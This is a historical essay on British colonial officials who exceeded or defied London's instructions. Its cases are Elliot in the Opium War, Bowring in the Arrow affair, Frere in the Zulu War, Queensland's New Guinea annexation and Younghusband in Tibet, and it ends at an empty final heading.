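News of the crisis began to reach London in August 1839. The merchants' memorial and two of Elliot's letters from May arrived on 21 September, and on 1 October the Cabinet chose war and decided to send an expedition to China. Chen points out in *Merchants of War and Peace* (2017) that ministers did not yet know that Elliot had fired on three Chinese warships off Kowloon on 4 September. He ran short of ammunition and withdrew after half an hour.

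Money was one of the Whig government's reasons for going to war with China. The government had no secure majority and did not want to ask Parliament for two million pounds to compensate opium dealers, so it decided that China should pay. Hobhouse, who had just backed the invasion of Afghanistan, recorded the meeting in his diary and remarked that ministers accused of doing nothing had now resolved on war with the master of a third of the human race.

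Chen holds a group of Canton merchants led by William Jardine and James Matheson mainly responsible. Matheson's newspaper, the *Canton Register*, had printed belligerent articles since 1830, and the group sent lobbyists to London in 1835 and again in 1839. They met Palmerston at least four times, gave him a plan of campaign and assured him the Chinese defences were weak. He later thanked Jardine for his "assistance and information". Another group of British merchants at Canton opposed war and thought foreigners should obey Chinese trade rules.

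Lobbying explains how Palmerston came to think the war winnable, but not why his colleagues agreed. *Palmerston, Parliament and Peking* (1994), Glenn Melancon's doctoral thesis, finds that several ministers doubted it was wise to fight such a populous empire. He argues that a political crisis that autumn made the government dependent on Radical MPs, whose constituents wanted to sell to China. A summary of his research in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Drugs, Violence, and National Honor* adds that ministers worried more about their honour and their hold on Parliament than about lost trade. The reviewer in Connections' *G. Melancon* thinks the argument about honour is somewhat exaggerated, because Melancon's own evidence supports it only for the meeting of 1 October.

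The opium trade still mattered a great deal to British revenue. The merchants told Palmerston that opium brought British India between £1 million and £1.5 million a year, and it also paid for Chinese tea. Peter Ward Fay, a historian of the war, estimates that the duties on tea raised about £3 million a year, or half the cost of the Royal Navy according to The Victorian Web.

Elliot's promise forced the Cabinet to decide quickly and made peace more expensive. Without it, ministers could have left the opium's owners to bear their own losses, as Palmerston had said they should. But Lin would still have detained a British official, and the merchants would still have wanted more ports. Ministers also had months to think before any troops sailed, so the home government itself ordered the war, although Elliot had helped create the need to decide.

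Ministers told Parliament as little as they could. According to Hansard, Lord John Russell told the Commons on 12 March 1840, more than five months after the Cabinet's decision, that India had orders to prepare but that there was no official news of a declaration of war. In April the opposition attacked the government for its instructions to its officers in China, for keeping too few ships there and for failing to suppress the smuggling. The government survived by nine votes. Hansard shows that when it asked for £173,442 for the expedition, one member tried to find out whether "compensation" for British property meant payment for the opium.

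The opium's owners were more confident. The *Bombay Times*, in an extract on houghton.hk's *China 1840-1842*, reported that month that well-informed people in London expected the owners to be paid, because the government would be unable to repudiate Elliot's conduct. Their printed case, Selborne's *Statement of claims of the British subjects interest in opium*, describes the opium in its title as surrendered "for the Public Service", which closely follows the wording of Elliot's order.

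The merchants had to wait until 1843 for payment. China paid six million dollars for the opium, a sum the Mint valued at £1,315,158, according to Hansard. That came to about £65 a chest, or between 44 and 66 per cent of what the merchants had said the opium was worth. The Crown had therefore used Chinese money to honour part of Elliot's promise.

### Dismissed for taking too little

By the time the expedition reached China in June 1840, Elliot had detailed orders. Palmerston wanted payment for the opium, for debts that Chinese merchants owed and for the cost of the expedition. He also wanted better terms of trade or an island. British forces were to hold Chusan, a large island near the mouth of the Yangtze, until China paid.

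Elliot settled for much less. On 20 January 1841 he published the terms he had agreed with Qishan, Lin's replacement, at Chuenpi, near Canton. China would cede Hong Kong, pay six million dollars over six years, treat British officials as equals and reopen trade at Canton. Elliot agreed to give up Chusan. British forces occupied Hong Kong on 26 January.

Palmerston wrote to Elliot on 21 April, 91 days after the terms appeared. He complained that Elliot had treated his instructions as "waste paper", and described Hong Kong as "a barren Island with hardly a House upon it". The money would not cover what Palmerston had demanded, and Elliot had given up Chusan, the island that was supposed to guarantee payment. Palmerston replaced him with Sir Henry Pottinger. The emperor dismissed Qishan too, for conceding too much.

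London could not have stopped the agreement once Elliot had begun to negotiate it, but faster letters might not have changed his mind. He already had Palmerston's orders and chose to accept less than they required, because he wanted to end the fighting and restart trade.

D'Urban had lost his post after taking too much land at the Cape, so British ministers did not always reward greed. But an official in Asia who compared Elliot with Raffles or, soon afterwards, Napier could reasonably conclude that exceeding his orders was safer than falling short of them. Selective ratification, in which a principal approves unauthorized acts that succeed and disowns those that fail, gives agents this kind of incentive.

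Pottinger found it hard to reverse even a convention that both governments had rejected. By the time Pottinger arrived in August 1841, Elliot had already sold land at Hong Kong. Pottinger banned further sales but let the earlier ones stand until London decided what to do with the island. He then left to continue the war, and A. R. Johnston, Elliot's former deputy, misunderstood the ban and began making new grants. Pottinger did not find out for months, and by then, he wrote, "the evil was done".

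Peel's government, which took office that autumn, had doubts about keeping Hong Kong permanently, but Pottinger disobeyed his orders and kept it. The Treaty of Nanking, which he signed in August 1842, ceded the island, opened five ports and made China pay 21 million dollars, including the six million for opium. He told the new foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, that Hong Kong was the one point on which he had intentionally exceeded his modified instructions. The government ratified the treaty and made him the colony's first governor, although Elliot had lost his post over an agreement that also included Hong Kong.

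Elliot's punishment was mild. He went on to govern Bermuda, Trinidad and St Helena, and became an admiral and a knight. Bursey (2018), in *Captain Elliot and the Founding of Hong Kong*, notes that Hong Kong has streets named after governors and even junior officials but hardly any public reminder of him.

### A lapsed register and a demand for an apology

Fourteen years after the treaty, two other British officials began a second war with China over a small ship called the *Arrow*. Hong Kong let some Chinese-owned vessels register as British, and Sir John Bowring, the colony's governor, knew that owners abused the privilege. *China* (2022), a digital copy of parliamentary papers from 1857, includes a letter he sent to London in March 1855. He wrote that a ship escaped the colony's jurisdiction as soon as it obtained a register, and that it then probably engaged in "every sort of fraudulent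 dealings".

On 8 October 1856 Chinese officers boarded the *Arrow* at Canton and arrested twelve of her crew on suspicion of piracy. Harry Parkes, the acting British consul, said they had also hauled down her British flag, but Chinese officials said no flag had been flying. According to J. Y. Wong's *Deadly Dreams* (1998), the ship had a Chinese owner, a Chinese crew and a British captain who admitted that he was master only in name. In port, with her flag down and her captain away, she could easily have passed for a Chinese vessel.

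Parkes demanded the return of the crew, a written apology and a promise to respect the British flag. But the *Arrow*'s register had expired on 27 September. Bowring discovered this and told Parkes on 11 October that the ship had no right to British protection. He still pursued the matter, reasoning that the Chinese officers had not known about the lapse and so had meant to insult the flag. On 14 November he assured Yeh, the imperial governor-general at Canton, that the ship had been flying the British flag lawfully.

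Bowring also saw a chance to settle an older quarrel. The British claimed a treaty right to enter the walled city of Canton, and Chinese officials had refused for years to let them in. "Cannot we use the opportunity and carry the City question?" he asked Parkes in a private letter. But in 1854 Lord Clarendon, the foreign secretary, had instructed him to treat the question with caution, because if a British threat failed, Britain would feel obliged to use force.

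Yeh sent back all twelve men on 22 October without an apology, so Parkes refused to accept them. The next day Rear-Admiral Sir Michael Seymour began taking the forts on the river below Canton, and on the 27th he opened fire on Yeh's official residence. Bowring then added a demand for entry to the city. Seymour breached the wall but could not hold the city. According to The Spectator (1956), he had too few men to capture Canton, while Yeh had gathered 20,000.

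Nobody in London could have intervened in time, because the fastest mail from Hong Kong took at least six weeks and Seymour opened fire nineteen days after the arrests. But Bowring was close enough to Canton to exchange letters with Parkes within days, and could have told him to accept the prisoners and close the matter.

Bowring would probably have obeyed a firm order from home. *Deadly Dreams* shows him writing anxiously to his son while he waited for London's reaction, and doubting that ministers would let him go on managing affairs. He admitted that he always feared "the character of the instructions from home". He also came to blame Parkes for his troubles and sent him back to his old post at Amoy, another treaty port.

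### The vote of March 1857

Reports of the quarrel reached London at the beginning of December 1856, and news of the bombardment followed around the end of the month. In January Clarendon wrote to approve what the officials at Canton had done. Palmerston, by now prime minister, had to decide whether to support officials who had started a conflict they could not end. Seymour had taken no territory worth having, so there was no conquest to keep or return.

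Lord Derby, the Conservative leader, moved against the government over the Arrow affair in the Lords on 24 February 1857, and Cobden did the same in the Commons two days later. Using documents the government itself had published, they accused Bowring of misleading Yeh about the ship's register, reviving the dispute over entry to Canton, and resorting to force too hastily. The Lords supported the government, but the Commons voted against it by 263 to 247 on 3 March.

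Palmerston called an election and campaigned against Yeh, whom he described as an "insolent barbarian". He won comfortably, and Cobden lost his seat. Bowring could hardly have learned of this in time to affect it. *Further Papers Relating to the Proceedings of Her Majesty's Naval Forces* lists a report he sent to Clarendon on 14 April, six weeks after the Commons vote and probably before he had heard of the vote.

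The Commons had voted to condemn what Bowring and Parkes did, but neither man suffered much for it. The government sent Lord Elgin with an army to take over the negotiations, but left Bowring as governor of Hong Kong until 1859. British and French troops captured Canton at the end of 1857, and in 1860 China ceded part of Kowloon, opposite Hong Kong. Parkes received a knighthood in 1862 and later became British minister to Japan, then to China.

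### Did London want the second war?

Wong's research supports two accounts of the *Arrow* war that seem at first to conflict. In *The personalities of imperialism*, part of his book, Wong (2009) finds that neither government expected the incident to cause a war, and that the personalities of Parkes, Bowring and Yeh were crucial. The review of the book in sehepunkte (2006) reports his conclusion that London had long been set on military confrontation with China when Parkes and Bowring seized on the incident.

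The ministers' letters contain evidence for both metropolitan and local causes. In 1850 Palmerston, then foreign secretary, wrote that the time was fast coming when Britain would have to "strike another Blow in China". Since 1854 Britain had also tried and failed to get China to revise the treaty. These are the metropolitan causes that Gallagher and Robinson would look for first. But a general willingness to fight was not an order to fight over the *Arrow*, and Clarendon had warned Bowring in 1854 not to risk force for the sake of entering Canton. Clarendon gave his approval in January 1857, after Seymour had already shelled the city, when disowning the attack would have embarrassed the government and pleased Yeh.

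Wong suggests that if ministers could have examined Parkes's plan first, they might have fought the war differently and under another name. This account seems the most convincing. With a telegraph to Hong Kong, Clarendon could have asked about the expired register before Seymour fired, and might have told Bowring to accept the return of the twelve men. But the dispute over the treaty would have remained, and Palmerston would probably have found a better occasion to press it.

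## Bartle Frere and the Zulu War of 1879

In 1878 the British government still had no telegraph cable to South Africa. That December Sir Bartle Frere, the high commissioner for southern Africa, sent an ultimatum to Cetshwayo, the Zulu king, without first showing it to ministers. A month later British troops invaded Zululand.

Frere had spent most of his career in India, where he had governed Bombay. He went to the Cape in 1877 because Lord Carnarvon, then colonial secretary, wanted to unite South Africa's British colonies and Boer republics in a confederation. Carnarvon resigned early in 1878, and his successor, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, inherited the policy with Frere already in office. As high commissioner, Frere outranked Sir Henry Bulwer, the lieutenant-governor of Natal, the British colony bordering Zululand.

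### A boundary award in the Zulus' favour

The Zulus had quarrelled for years with the Boers of the Transvaal over a stretch of good grazing land on their border. When Britain annexed the Transvaal in 1877, it took over the Boer side of the quarrel. Cetshwayo agreed to arbitration, and three commissioners from Natal began hearing evidence in March 1878. The Liberal MP Sir Charles Dilke said in a speech recorded in Hansard that the commissioners decided one of the Transvaal's documents was a fabrication. It described a meeting in March 1861 with a British official who had not arrived until May.

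Frere heard in mid-April that the commissioners would favour the Zulus, and he had their report by early July. He announced the award on 11 December, the same day as the ultimatum. Dilke accused him of using the interval to prepare for war. Hicks Beach replied that Frere had been busy ending another war in the Cape Colony and could not get to Natal before September. This explains only part of the delay, since Frere had time to dispute the findings by letter in July and August.

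The award gave the disputed land to the Zulus but let the Boer farmers there stay, under British protection. The farmers would pay no more for their farms than they had paid the Transvaal. According to Hansard, Lord Lansdowne complained in the Lords that the Zulus would get the territory in theory while somebody else used it. Hicks Beach defended the arrangement, noting that Britain had recognized existing farm titles when it took over Griqualand West, a diamond-mining district, in 1871. But Bulwer had already explained to Frere that the Zulus wanted to live on and use the land, and that they knew sovereignty over a country full of white farmers would be worth little.

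### The ultimatum

Frere gave Cetshwayo twenty days to hand over certain men and cattle, and thirty to accept the rest of his demands. The main ones were:

- to surrender the sons of Sihayo, a chief, who had crossed into Natal in July, seized two of his runaway wives and reportedly killed them
- to pay cattle as a fine for that raid, and for detaining two British surveyors on the border
- to surrender Mbilini, a Swazi prince whom the British accused of raiding their territory
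- to keep the promises about justice that he had made at his coronation in 1873
- to let missionaries return
- to accept a British Resident
- to disband his army, and call it out again only with British consent.

Cetshwayo could have met some of these demands. He had already offered £50 in compensation for the raid, and after the ultimatum he collected up to a thousand cattle. Bad weather, the short deadline and early British cattle raids kept the herd from reaching Natal. He probably never meant to hand over Sihayo's sons, and Bulwer had thought a fine on the whole nation would be easier to obtain than the men.

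Cetshwayo could not disband the army and keep real power as king. Almost every adult man belonged to a regiment, and the young men needed the king's permission to marry, so he also governed through the regiments. Lansdowne said that both Bulwer and Sir Theophilus Shepstone, the administrator of the Transvaal, had warned Frere that Cetshwayo would refuse. Yet both men eventually supported the terms, and Bulwer wrote that he entirely concurred in them. Frere said he would have postponed the invasion if Cetshwayo had tried to open discussions, but this is hard to believe because the central demand left so little to discuss.

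The demand about missionaries also went against an earlier instruction from Carnarvon, who had told the Natal government that Britain would not force the king to keep missionaries in his country. Hicks Beach later said he regretted that Frere had included the demand.

### When a letter could still have stopped the war

Most of the dates below come from what ministers and MPs told Parliament in March 1879. The rows in bold are estimates. They assume that a letter took 25 days from London to Cape Town, as Frere's letter of 10 September did in the other direction, and that somebody in Cape Town then telegraphed its contents to Natal.

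| Date | What happened | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 1878 | Frere, at Cape Town, suggests sending more troops | London, 5 October |
| 30 September | Lord Chelmsford, the commander in Natal, asks for three more battalions for defence | London, 1 November |
| 5 October | Hicks Beach telegraphs that he will wait for more information and sees a good chance of avoiding war | |
| 17 October | Hicks Beach refuses the troops | Frere replies on 10 December |
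| 5 November | Frere telegraphs that he needs troops urgently | London, 23 November |
| **About 16 November** | **Last letter that could have stopped the ultimatum** | |
| 19 November | Frere telegraphs that he has asked Cetshwayo to send men to receive the boundary award | London, by 16 December |
| 21 November | Hicks Beach sends troops, for defence only | Probably after the ultimatum |
| 11 December | Frere's representatives deliver the ultimatum | |
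| **About 17 December** | **Last letter that could have stopped the invasion** | |
| 18 December | Hicks Beach repeats that the troops are not for aggression | Probably after the invasion |
| 19 December | London learns of the main demands | |
| 2 January 1879 | The full terms reach London | |
| 11 January | British troops invade Zululand | |
| 22 January | A Zulu army destroys the British camp at Isandlwana | London, 11 February |
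| 23 January | Hicks Beach writes that he regrets Frere did not consult him | |
| 19 March | Hicks Beach censures Frere | |

To arrive before the invasion, a letter would have had to leave London two days before ministers knew what Frere was demanding. A telegram might still have arrived in time, because London could wire a message to Madeira, where a steamer picked it up for the Cape. Frere's message of 5 November had taken 18 days by a similar route in the other direction. At that speed, an order telegraphed by about 24 December could have reached Natal before the invasion.

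Ministers had five days to act on a dispatch that had arrived without its enclosures, and they had that long only if a steamer was due at the right time. When the telegram of 5 November reached London, Hicks Beach sent no answer. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that his letter of the 21st had practically answered it and that a telegram to Madeira would have missed the earlier ship.

But ministers do not seem to have tried to use those five days in December. The critics who went through the published dispatches in Parliament mentioned no order to stop. Lansdowne said when ministers learned of the demand to disband the army, they wrote to Frere that his action seemed to meet the requirements of the case. Hicks Beach also thought Britain could not safely withdraw the terms once Frere had presented them. If he was right, ministers would have had to intervene by mid-November, when they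 had several requests for troops but did not yet know about the ultimatum.

Ministers learned little from Frere's telegram of 19 November. It mentioned the award and "further communications regarding our future relations", but did not mention the army. On 16 December, five days after the Zulus received the ultimatum, an MP asked about a press report that Frere had issued one. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach read out the telegram and said there was good reason to hope for a peaceful settlement.

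### "I cannot really control him without a telegraph"

Hicks Beach made this remark about Frere in a letter of 3 November 1878 to the prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield (Benjamin Disraeli). *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes it as evidence that slow communications weakened the capital's control, citing a later history rather than the letter. Some accounts give a longer version, in which Hicks Beach adds that he is not sure he could control Frere even with a telegraph.

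In the short version Hicks Beach blames the distance, but with that addition he also doubts that Frere would obey. Even the short version shows only that he thought a telegraph was necessary, not that he thought it would be enough. He also had a reason to mention the missing cable, because he was preparing his prime minister for a war that neither of them wanted.

Ministers believed that the telegraph restrained their officials in India, though they had less reason for confidence than they claimed. On 27 March 1879, the day the Commons debated Frere's conduct, an MP asked whether the government of India had orders not to start a war with Burma. The answer in Hansard was that the telegraph kept London in easy communication with India, and that ministers could rely on the government there to take no important step without their consent. Only six months earlier, the viceroy, Lord Lytton, had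 sent a mission towards Kabul although ministers had told him to wait, and the quarrel that followed led to another war in Afghanistan.

Frere had certainly ignored advice. When Hicks Beach refused him extra troops on 17 October, he said he was confident that prudence and a friendly spirit could prevent war. Frere had that refusal in front of him on 10 December, when he wrote that he would do his best without the troops, and he delivered his ultimatum the next day. But Hicks Beach had expressed a hope, and had not forbidden Frere to make demands on Cetshwayo. The vagueness of the November telegram suggests that Frere expected ministers to object if they knew more, and he would have had less reason to be vague if he had intended to defy them anyway. He would probably have obeyed a flat order not to send the ultimatum, although he would have argued about it at length.

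### Frere's war or Carnarvon's?

In March 1879, critics attacked the government on opposite grounds. Dilke argued that Frere had hidden his plans from ministers. Colonel William Mure, another MP, argued that Frere and Chelmsford had given ministers so many warnings that they should have expected an invasion and sent enough troops for it. One of the government's supporters said that these charges contradicted each other. Both were partly right, because Frere wrote repeatedly that war was coming but did not say plainly that he was going to start it.

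Those who hold Frere mainly responsible can point out that ministers asked him several times to avoid war, and that the troops they sent were for defence. They can also point to his treatment of the evidence, since he told London that 40,000 to 60,000 Zulu soldiers were burning to drive out the whites. General Sir Arthur Cunynghame, Chelmsford's predecessor, put the Zulu army at no more than 20,000 and thought Cetshwayo friendly. Cunynghame's figure was probably too low, but Cetshwayo had lived beside Natal for years without invading it, even when the colony had hardly any troops.

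Other historians give more weight to confederation, which a strong Zulu kingdom made harder. Natal's settlers feared the Zulus, and the Transvaal's Boers, who resented annexation, wanted Zulu land. Breaking Zulu power would have shown the Boers that they gained something from British rule. Viscount Cranbrook, a minister, argued in the Lords for keeping Frere because he had been sent to achieve confederation. London had also been slow to discourage Frere's larger plans. In a dispatch of 30 July 1878, Frere wrote that Britain would sooner or later have to extend a protectorate over all the peoples between the Transvaal and the sea. The government answered that it would not express a definite opinion.

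Employers had an interest too, because farms, railways and diamond mines needed African workers, while the Zulu regiments kept thousands of young men in the king's service. Hicks Beach told the Commons he wanted Africans to acquire "habits of labour and industry" that would make them useful to the colonies. He was talking about Africans already under colonial rule, so the remark is better evidence of what British officials wanted from Africans than of why Frere went to war. Not all settlers wanted the war. Bulwer's government in Natal, the colony most exposed to a Zulu attack, argued for peace until the autumn.

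Confederation explains well why Frere wanted to break the Zulu kingdom, but not why the war began in January 1879. Ministers had just gone to war in Afghanistan and did not want a second war. Carnarvon, who had chosen Frere and given him his task, was no longer in office to tell him that it could wait. Frere was carrying out Carnarvon's policy under a successor who seems to have been less committed to it, and slow letters made it easier for Frere to go on as before.

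### Censure, recall and annexation

In a mild letter of 23 January, Hicks Beach regretted that Frere had not consulted the government, but said he did not wish to question the policy and hoped it would succeed. He did not yet know that the Zulus had killed about 1,300 men on the British side at Isandlwana the day before.

The censure of 19 March was much harsher. Hicks Beach now found no evidence of the "urgent necessity for immediate action" that alone could have justified Frere. He wrote that Chelmsford's forces could have protected Natal while Frere consulted London. The Spectator reported that the government published this rebuke two days later, just before the debates in Parliament.

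General Sir Alexander Gordon, an MP, said that nobody would have heard of the reprimand if the policy had succeeded. Ministers answered that they had been waiting in January for Frere's explanation. The January letter partly supports their answer, because it already contained the complaint about consultation. But Hicks Beach had wished Frere success in a war he had not authorized, and he seems unlikely to have published such a rebuke after a quick victory.

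The government still kept Frere in office. Cranbrook argued in his defence that there was no telegraph and that Frere was nearly a month from home. Hicks Beach said that another governor who disobeyed directions had received a censure ten times as severe, yet had kept his post and now governed one of the Empire's most important colonies. Hicks Beach meant to show that Frere's treatment was normal, but the story could also have encouraged an ambitious governor to disobey.

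The government won the votes in both Houses. It had already told Frere that he could not annex Zululand or settle the terms of peace. In May it sent General Sir Garnet Wolseley as high commissioner for Natal, the Transvaal and Zululand, leaving Frere with the Cape. Chelmsford, with large reinforcements, defeated the Zulus at Ulundi on 4 July, before Wolseley could take over the army. British troops captured Cetshwayo in August. Wolseley then divided the kingdom among thirteen chiefs, and Britain did not annex it.

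Confederation failed in the Cape parliament in June 1880, which removed the main argument for keeping Frere. Gladstone's new Liberal government recalled him that summer. In Zululand the settlement broke down into civil war, and Boers took part of the country. Britain annexed most of the rest in 1887. *Inadvertent Expansion* describes Frere as having independently conquered Zululand in 1879, but he acted independently only in launching the invasion. London sent the troops that won the war, and a different government annexed the territory eight years later.

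## Colonies that expanded on their own account

London could censure Frere and send another man to take over his work, but it had no such power over Sir Thomas McIlwraith, the premier of Queensland, because he owed his office to an elected parliament in Brisbane. On 4 April 1883 Henry Chester, a Queensland magistrate acting on McIlwraith's instructions, raised the British flag at Port Moresby and claimed the eastern half of New Guinea for the queen. The Dutch already claimed the western half.

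*Political Demand Channels in the Processes of American and British Imperial Expansion* (1975) finds British expansion harder to explain than American expansion because demands for it also came from within the overseas Empire, as in the subimperialism Fieldhouse described.

### Queensland asks, then acts

McIlwraith asked for Britain's approval before acting. On 26 February 1883 he telegraphed Thomas Archer, Queensland's representative in London, to press for annexation. He promised that Queensland would pay to govern the territory and would take possession "on receipt of Imperial authority by cable", so he knew he needed that authority.

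The correspondence is in the New Zealand General Assembly's *Confederation and Annexation. New Guinea*. Within days Archer saw Lord Derby, the colonial secretary, who said he needed a full explanation of the plan and had to consult the Cabinet. On 8 March Derby sent his questions by sea to Sir Arthur Kennedy, the governor of Queensland. McIlwraith's own detailed case left Brisbane by mail on 14 March. Chester raised the flag three weeks later, before either letter could have arrived.

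Derby learned of the annexation from a Reuters telegram in the newspapers on 14 April. According to Hansard, he told the Lords on 20 April that he had cabled Kennedy for an explanation and received an answer two days later.

Slow communication explains very little about this annexation. London had 37 days between the request and the annexation, and could exchange telegrams with Brisbane in two or three days. But Derby answered the telegraphed request at the speed of the post. By his own account to the Lords, he carefully avoided encouraging or discouraging the scheme, and that left McIlwraith room to act. A telegram telling Queensland to wait might have been enough to stop him, since Kennedy, whom London had appointed, had to authorize the annexation.

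Derby told the Lords that raising a flag did not bind the government. On 1 June he cabled to ask what specific information had made Queensland expect a foreign occupation. The reply arrived on the 4th and mentioned general rumours about Germany and Italy, and a particular one about the *Carola*, a German warship that had left Sydney in March. Soon afterwards Gladstone, the prime minister, told the Commons that the annexation was "clearly null in point of law", as Hansard's *Western Islands of the Pacific* records. Derby sent the formal refusal on 11 July, regretting that Queensland's ministers had used powers they did not possess "without apparent necessity".

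McIlwraith replied that political necessity was largely the pressure of public opinion, and that the Australian press and the other colonies supported him. An appointed governor could hardly have defended himself to a minister in this way. McIlwraith also wrote that he had always known the annexation would depend on London's later approval. He thought colonies had usually grown through actions that were ratified afterwards.

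Derby had said in Parliament that Britain would regard a foreign settlement in New Guinea as an unfriendly act. McIlwraith, who had just attempted a fait accompli himself, pointed out that by the time Britain objected, the act "must have been already accomplished", and Britain could only express regret or go to war.

### Germany or cheap labour?

Queensland's evidence of a German threat was thin. In November 1882 a German newspaper, the *Allgemeine Zeitung*, recommended New Guinea as a plantation colony, a "German Java". The Royal Colonial Institute, a London society that favoured imperial expansion, passed the article to Archer, who sent it to Brisbane. *Annexation New Guinea*, a contributor's article in the Queenslander in July 1883, called the fear groundless because the German press had hardly noticed the annexation. Alexander Stuart, the premier of New South Wales, wanted New Guinea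 to be British, but he told McIlwraith that he had offered Derby "your strong feelings as evidencing the facts".

Overlack (1978) describes considerable anxiety in New Zealand and eastern Australia about unclaimed Pacific territory, and treats the annexation as an attempt to force Britain to act.

Critics suspected that Queensland really wanted workers for its sugar plantations. Queensland State Archives' *Despatch from Governor Musgrave to the Secretary of State and Colonies* describes McIlwraith as only "allegedly" concerned about Germany. In May 1883, the Irish MP Justin McCarthy asked ministers about a press report that planters planned to bring in labourers from New Guinea, according to Hansard.

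McIlwraith denied in September that any labour ship had cleared a Queensland port for New Guinea. But in June the missionary James Chalmers and the Russian explorer Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay had sent Derby a newspaper report about the brigantine *Fanny*. The ship had left the sugar port of Mackay for New Guinea on 19 March, sixteen days before Chester raised the flag, and its owners hoped for a "plentiful supply of labour". McIlwraith's denial may have been technically true, if the ship's papers named another destination, but it was misleading.

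Labour was probably not the government's main motive, whatever the planters wanted. Victoria, which grew no sugar, strongly supported annexation. In June McIlwraith told Archer that a Crown colony would be acceptable, even though London would then have controlled the recruiters.

As at the Cape, colonists soon caused disorder that became another argument for British annexation. In September Chalmers reported that a trader, apparently acting for a Sydney syndicate, had bought 15,000 acres for little more than a penny an acre from people who did not own them. The acting governor of Queensland cited the purchase as a reason to establish British rule at once.

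### A protectorate over the south-east

Derby had said he might reconsider if the colonies acted together and paid. Their representatives met in Sydney at the end of 1883, asked Britain to take eastern New Guinea, and agreed to recommend that their parliaments contribute. By May 1884 no colony had provided any money. Derby then named a price of £15,000 for a year, in a letter printed in the New Zealand General Assembly's *Confederation and Annexation. Lord Derby's Despatch Respecting a Federal Council*. By early July every colony except New Zealand, which was in a political crisis, had agreed. Queensland and Victoria guaranteed any shortfall.

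In the same letter, Derby wrote that he was confident no foreign power had designs on New Guinea. Six months later, in November 1884, Germany annexed the north-east, and Britain declared a protectorate over the south-east. James Service, the premier of Victoria, had already written on 17 September that the colonies had "gained something as regards Guinea", so London had evidently decided to take part of it before the Germans acted. Queensland State Archives, however, presents the British move as a response to Germany.

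McIlwraith's fear turned out to be more justified than his evidence suggested. The agitation may also have helped to attract Germany. Stuart had worried in August 1883 that the publicity would make some other nation want the island. Queensland's voters, not London, had removed McIlwraith from office by the end of 1883. The Colonial Office told the protectorate's first special commissioner, Major-General Peter Scratchley, to obstruct anyone recruiting New Guineans to work elsewhere, so any planters who had backed annexation for the labour gained nothing.

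### The land Glenelg returned

The Cape in 1835 had much less power to resist London than Queensland did. D'Urban had annexed Xhosa land between the Keiskamma and Kei rivers, and when Glenelg told him to prepare to give it up, he complied.

*Inadvertent Expansion* attributes the decision to the land's apparent worthlessness and to public revulsion at the treatment of the people living there. These reasons explain why Glenelg gave the order better than why it held. The Cape had no elected parliament until 1854, so settlers who wanted the land could petition and complain but had no ministry of their own to press their case. The colony also relied on British regular troops, who took their orders from London. Few colonists had moved onto the land, and no rival European power was waiting to claim it if Britain left. Derby mistakenly thought New Guinea was also safe from rival claims.

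The colony gave up the land by the end of 1836 and made treaties with the Xhosa chiefs as independent rulers. War broke out again in 1846. In December 1847 a new governor, Sir Harry Smith, annexed much the same land, which he had administered under D'Urban during the first annexation, and this time London kept it.

Slow mail had allowed D'Urban to take the land, but it had little to do with how long Glenelg's reversal lasted. The reversal ended when another expensive war made annexation look worthwhile to ministers who did not share Glenelg's views.

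### Curzon and the road to Lhasa

The Government of India had its own army and revenue, no voters to satisfy, and, after a century of wars with its neighbours, firm views about its borders. In 1903 the viceroy, Lord Curzon, wanted to send a mission to Lhasa, the Tibetan capital. The Tibetans had ignored trade rules that Britain had agreed with China, their nominal overlord, and Curzon had failed to open direct communication with the Dalai Lama, Tibet's ruler. He had also heard rumours of a secret agreement between Tibet and Russia, which Russia denied.

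Curzon could not order an invasion of Tibet on his own authority. Younghusband (1910), in *India and Tibet*, explains that the viceroy needed the support of at least three of his six councillors and the approval of the secretary of state for India, who in turn needed the backing of his own council and the Cabinet. Sir Francis Younghusband led the mission and had an interest in presenting it as a decision that many cautious men had approved. But ministers in London did authorize each stage of his advance.

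Ministers in London began by allowing talks at Khamba Jong, just inside Tibet, where the Tibetan delegates refused even to report to Lhasa. London then approved an advance to Gyantse, on the road to the capital. In March 1904 Younghusband's escort killed several hundred Tibetans who were blocking the way at Guru. After Tibetan troops attacked the mission at Gyantse, London allowed it to go on to Lhasa. Each time ministers had to choose between another advance and a public failure, and they relied heavily on reports from the men who wanted to advance. A government with an army could therefore involve London in a conquest by stages instead of presenting it with a completed one.

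### The treaty and the twelve-day telegraph

The Government of India wanted a permanent British agent at Lhasa, an indemnity, and the occupation of the Chumbi Valley, a strip of Tibet between Sikkim and Bhutan. Ministers thought this excessive, partly because they had given Russia assurances about Tibet. On 7 September 1904, Younghusband signed a treaty that went beyond the limits ministers had set. The treaty's indemnity was 7.5 million rupees, or about £500,000.

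| | London's limit | Treaty of 7 September | After London's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | As much as Tibet could pay in three years | 75 lakhs over 75 years | 25 lakhs |
| Chumbi Valley | British occupation as security for the indemnity | Occupation until Tibet had paid in full | Occupation until Tibet had paid three instalments |
| Agent at Gyantse | No right to visit Lhasa | Could visit Lhasa on certain conditions | No right to visit Lhasa |

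British troops would also stay in the valley until trade markets in Tibet had been open for three years. The first instalment was due on 1 January 1906, and the last would have been due in 1980.

The Tibetans had asked for more time to pay, and Younghusband agreed because the army wanted to leave before winter. According to the summary in *India and Tibet*, the Government of India defended him in a letter of 6 October, arguing that he would have carried out his instructions to the letter if communication with him had not taken twelve days "even by telegraph". The telegraph line must have stopped short of Lhasa, with messengers carrying telegrams the rest of the way. If he had asked about the 75 instalments on the day he signed, he could not have had an answer before 19 September.

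In February 1905 the Spectator argued that Younghusband's instructions had left him free to settle the size of the indemnity and how Tibet would pay it, though it agreed that a 75-year occupation would have been a mistake. It also suggested that he thought a telegram of 3 August did not apply to something the Tibetans offered voluntarily. This defence is fair on the indemnity but poor on the visits to Lhasa, which London had already ruled out.

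Younghusband seems to have obeyed orders when he could find no way to avoid them. He did not demand a permanent agent at Lhasa, though the Government of India wanted one. But after he signed the treaty, London asked whether he could tell the Tibetans that Britain would reduce the indemnity if they kept the terms. He left without telling them, and later explained that his stay was short and that it was undesirable to alter a treaty so soon.

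Lord Ampthill, acting viceroy while Curzon was on leave, ratified the treaty on 11 November with a declaration that reduced its terms, which appears in the text published by TPPRC, a Tibetan research centre. London could reverse Younghusband easily because the Tibetans had no reason to object to a smaller debt and a shorter occupation, and no settlers had moved in. London retained Tibet's promise, printed in the *Directory and Chronicle 1913* (1913), to cede no territory to a foreign power without British consent. Younghusband received both a public rebuke and a knighthood. British troops left the Chumbi Valley in 1908.

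### Who paid

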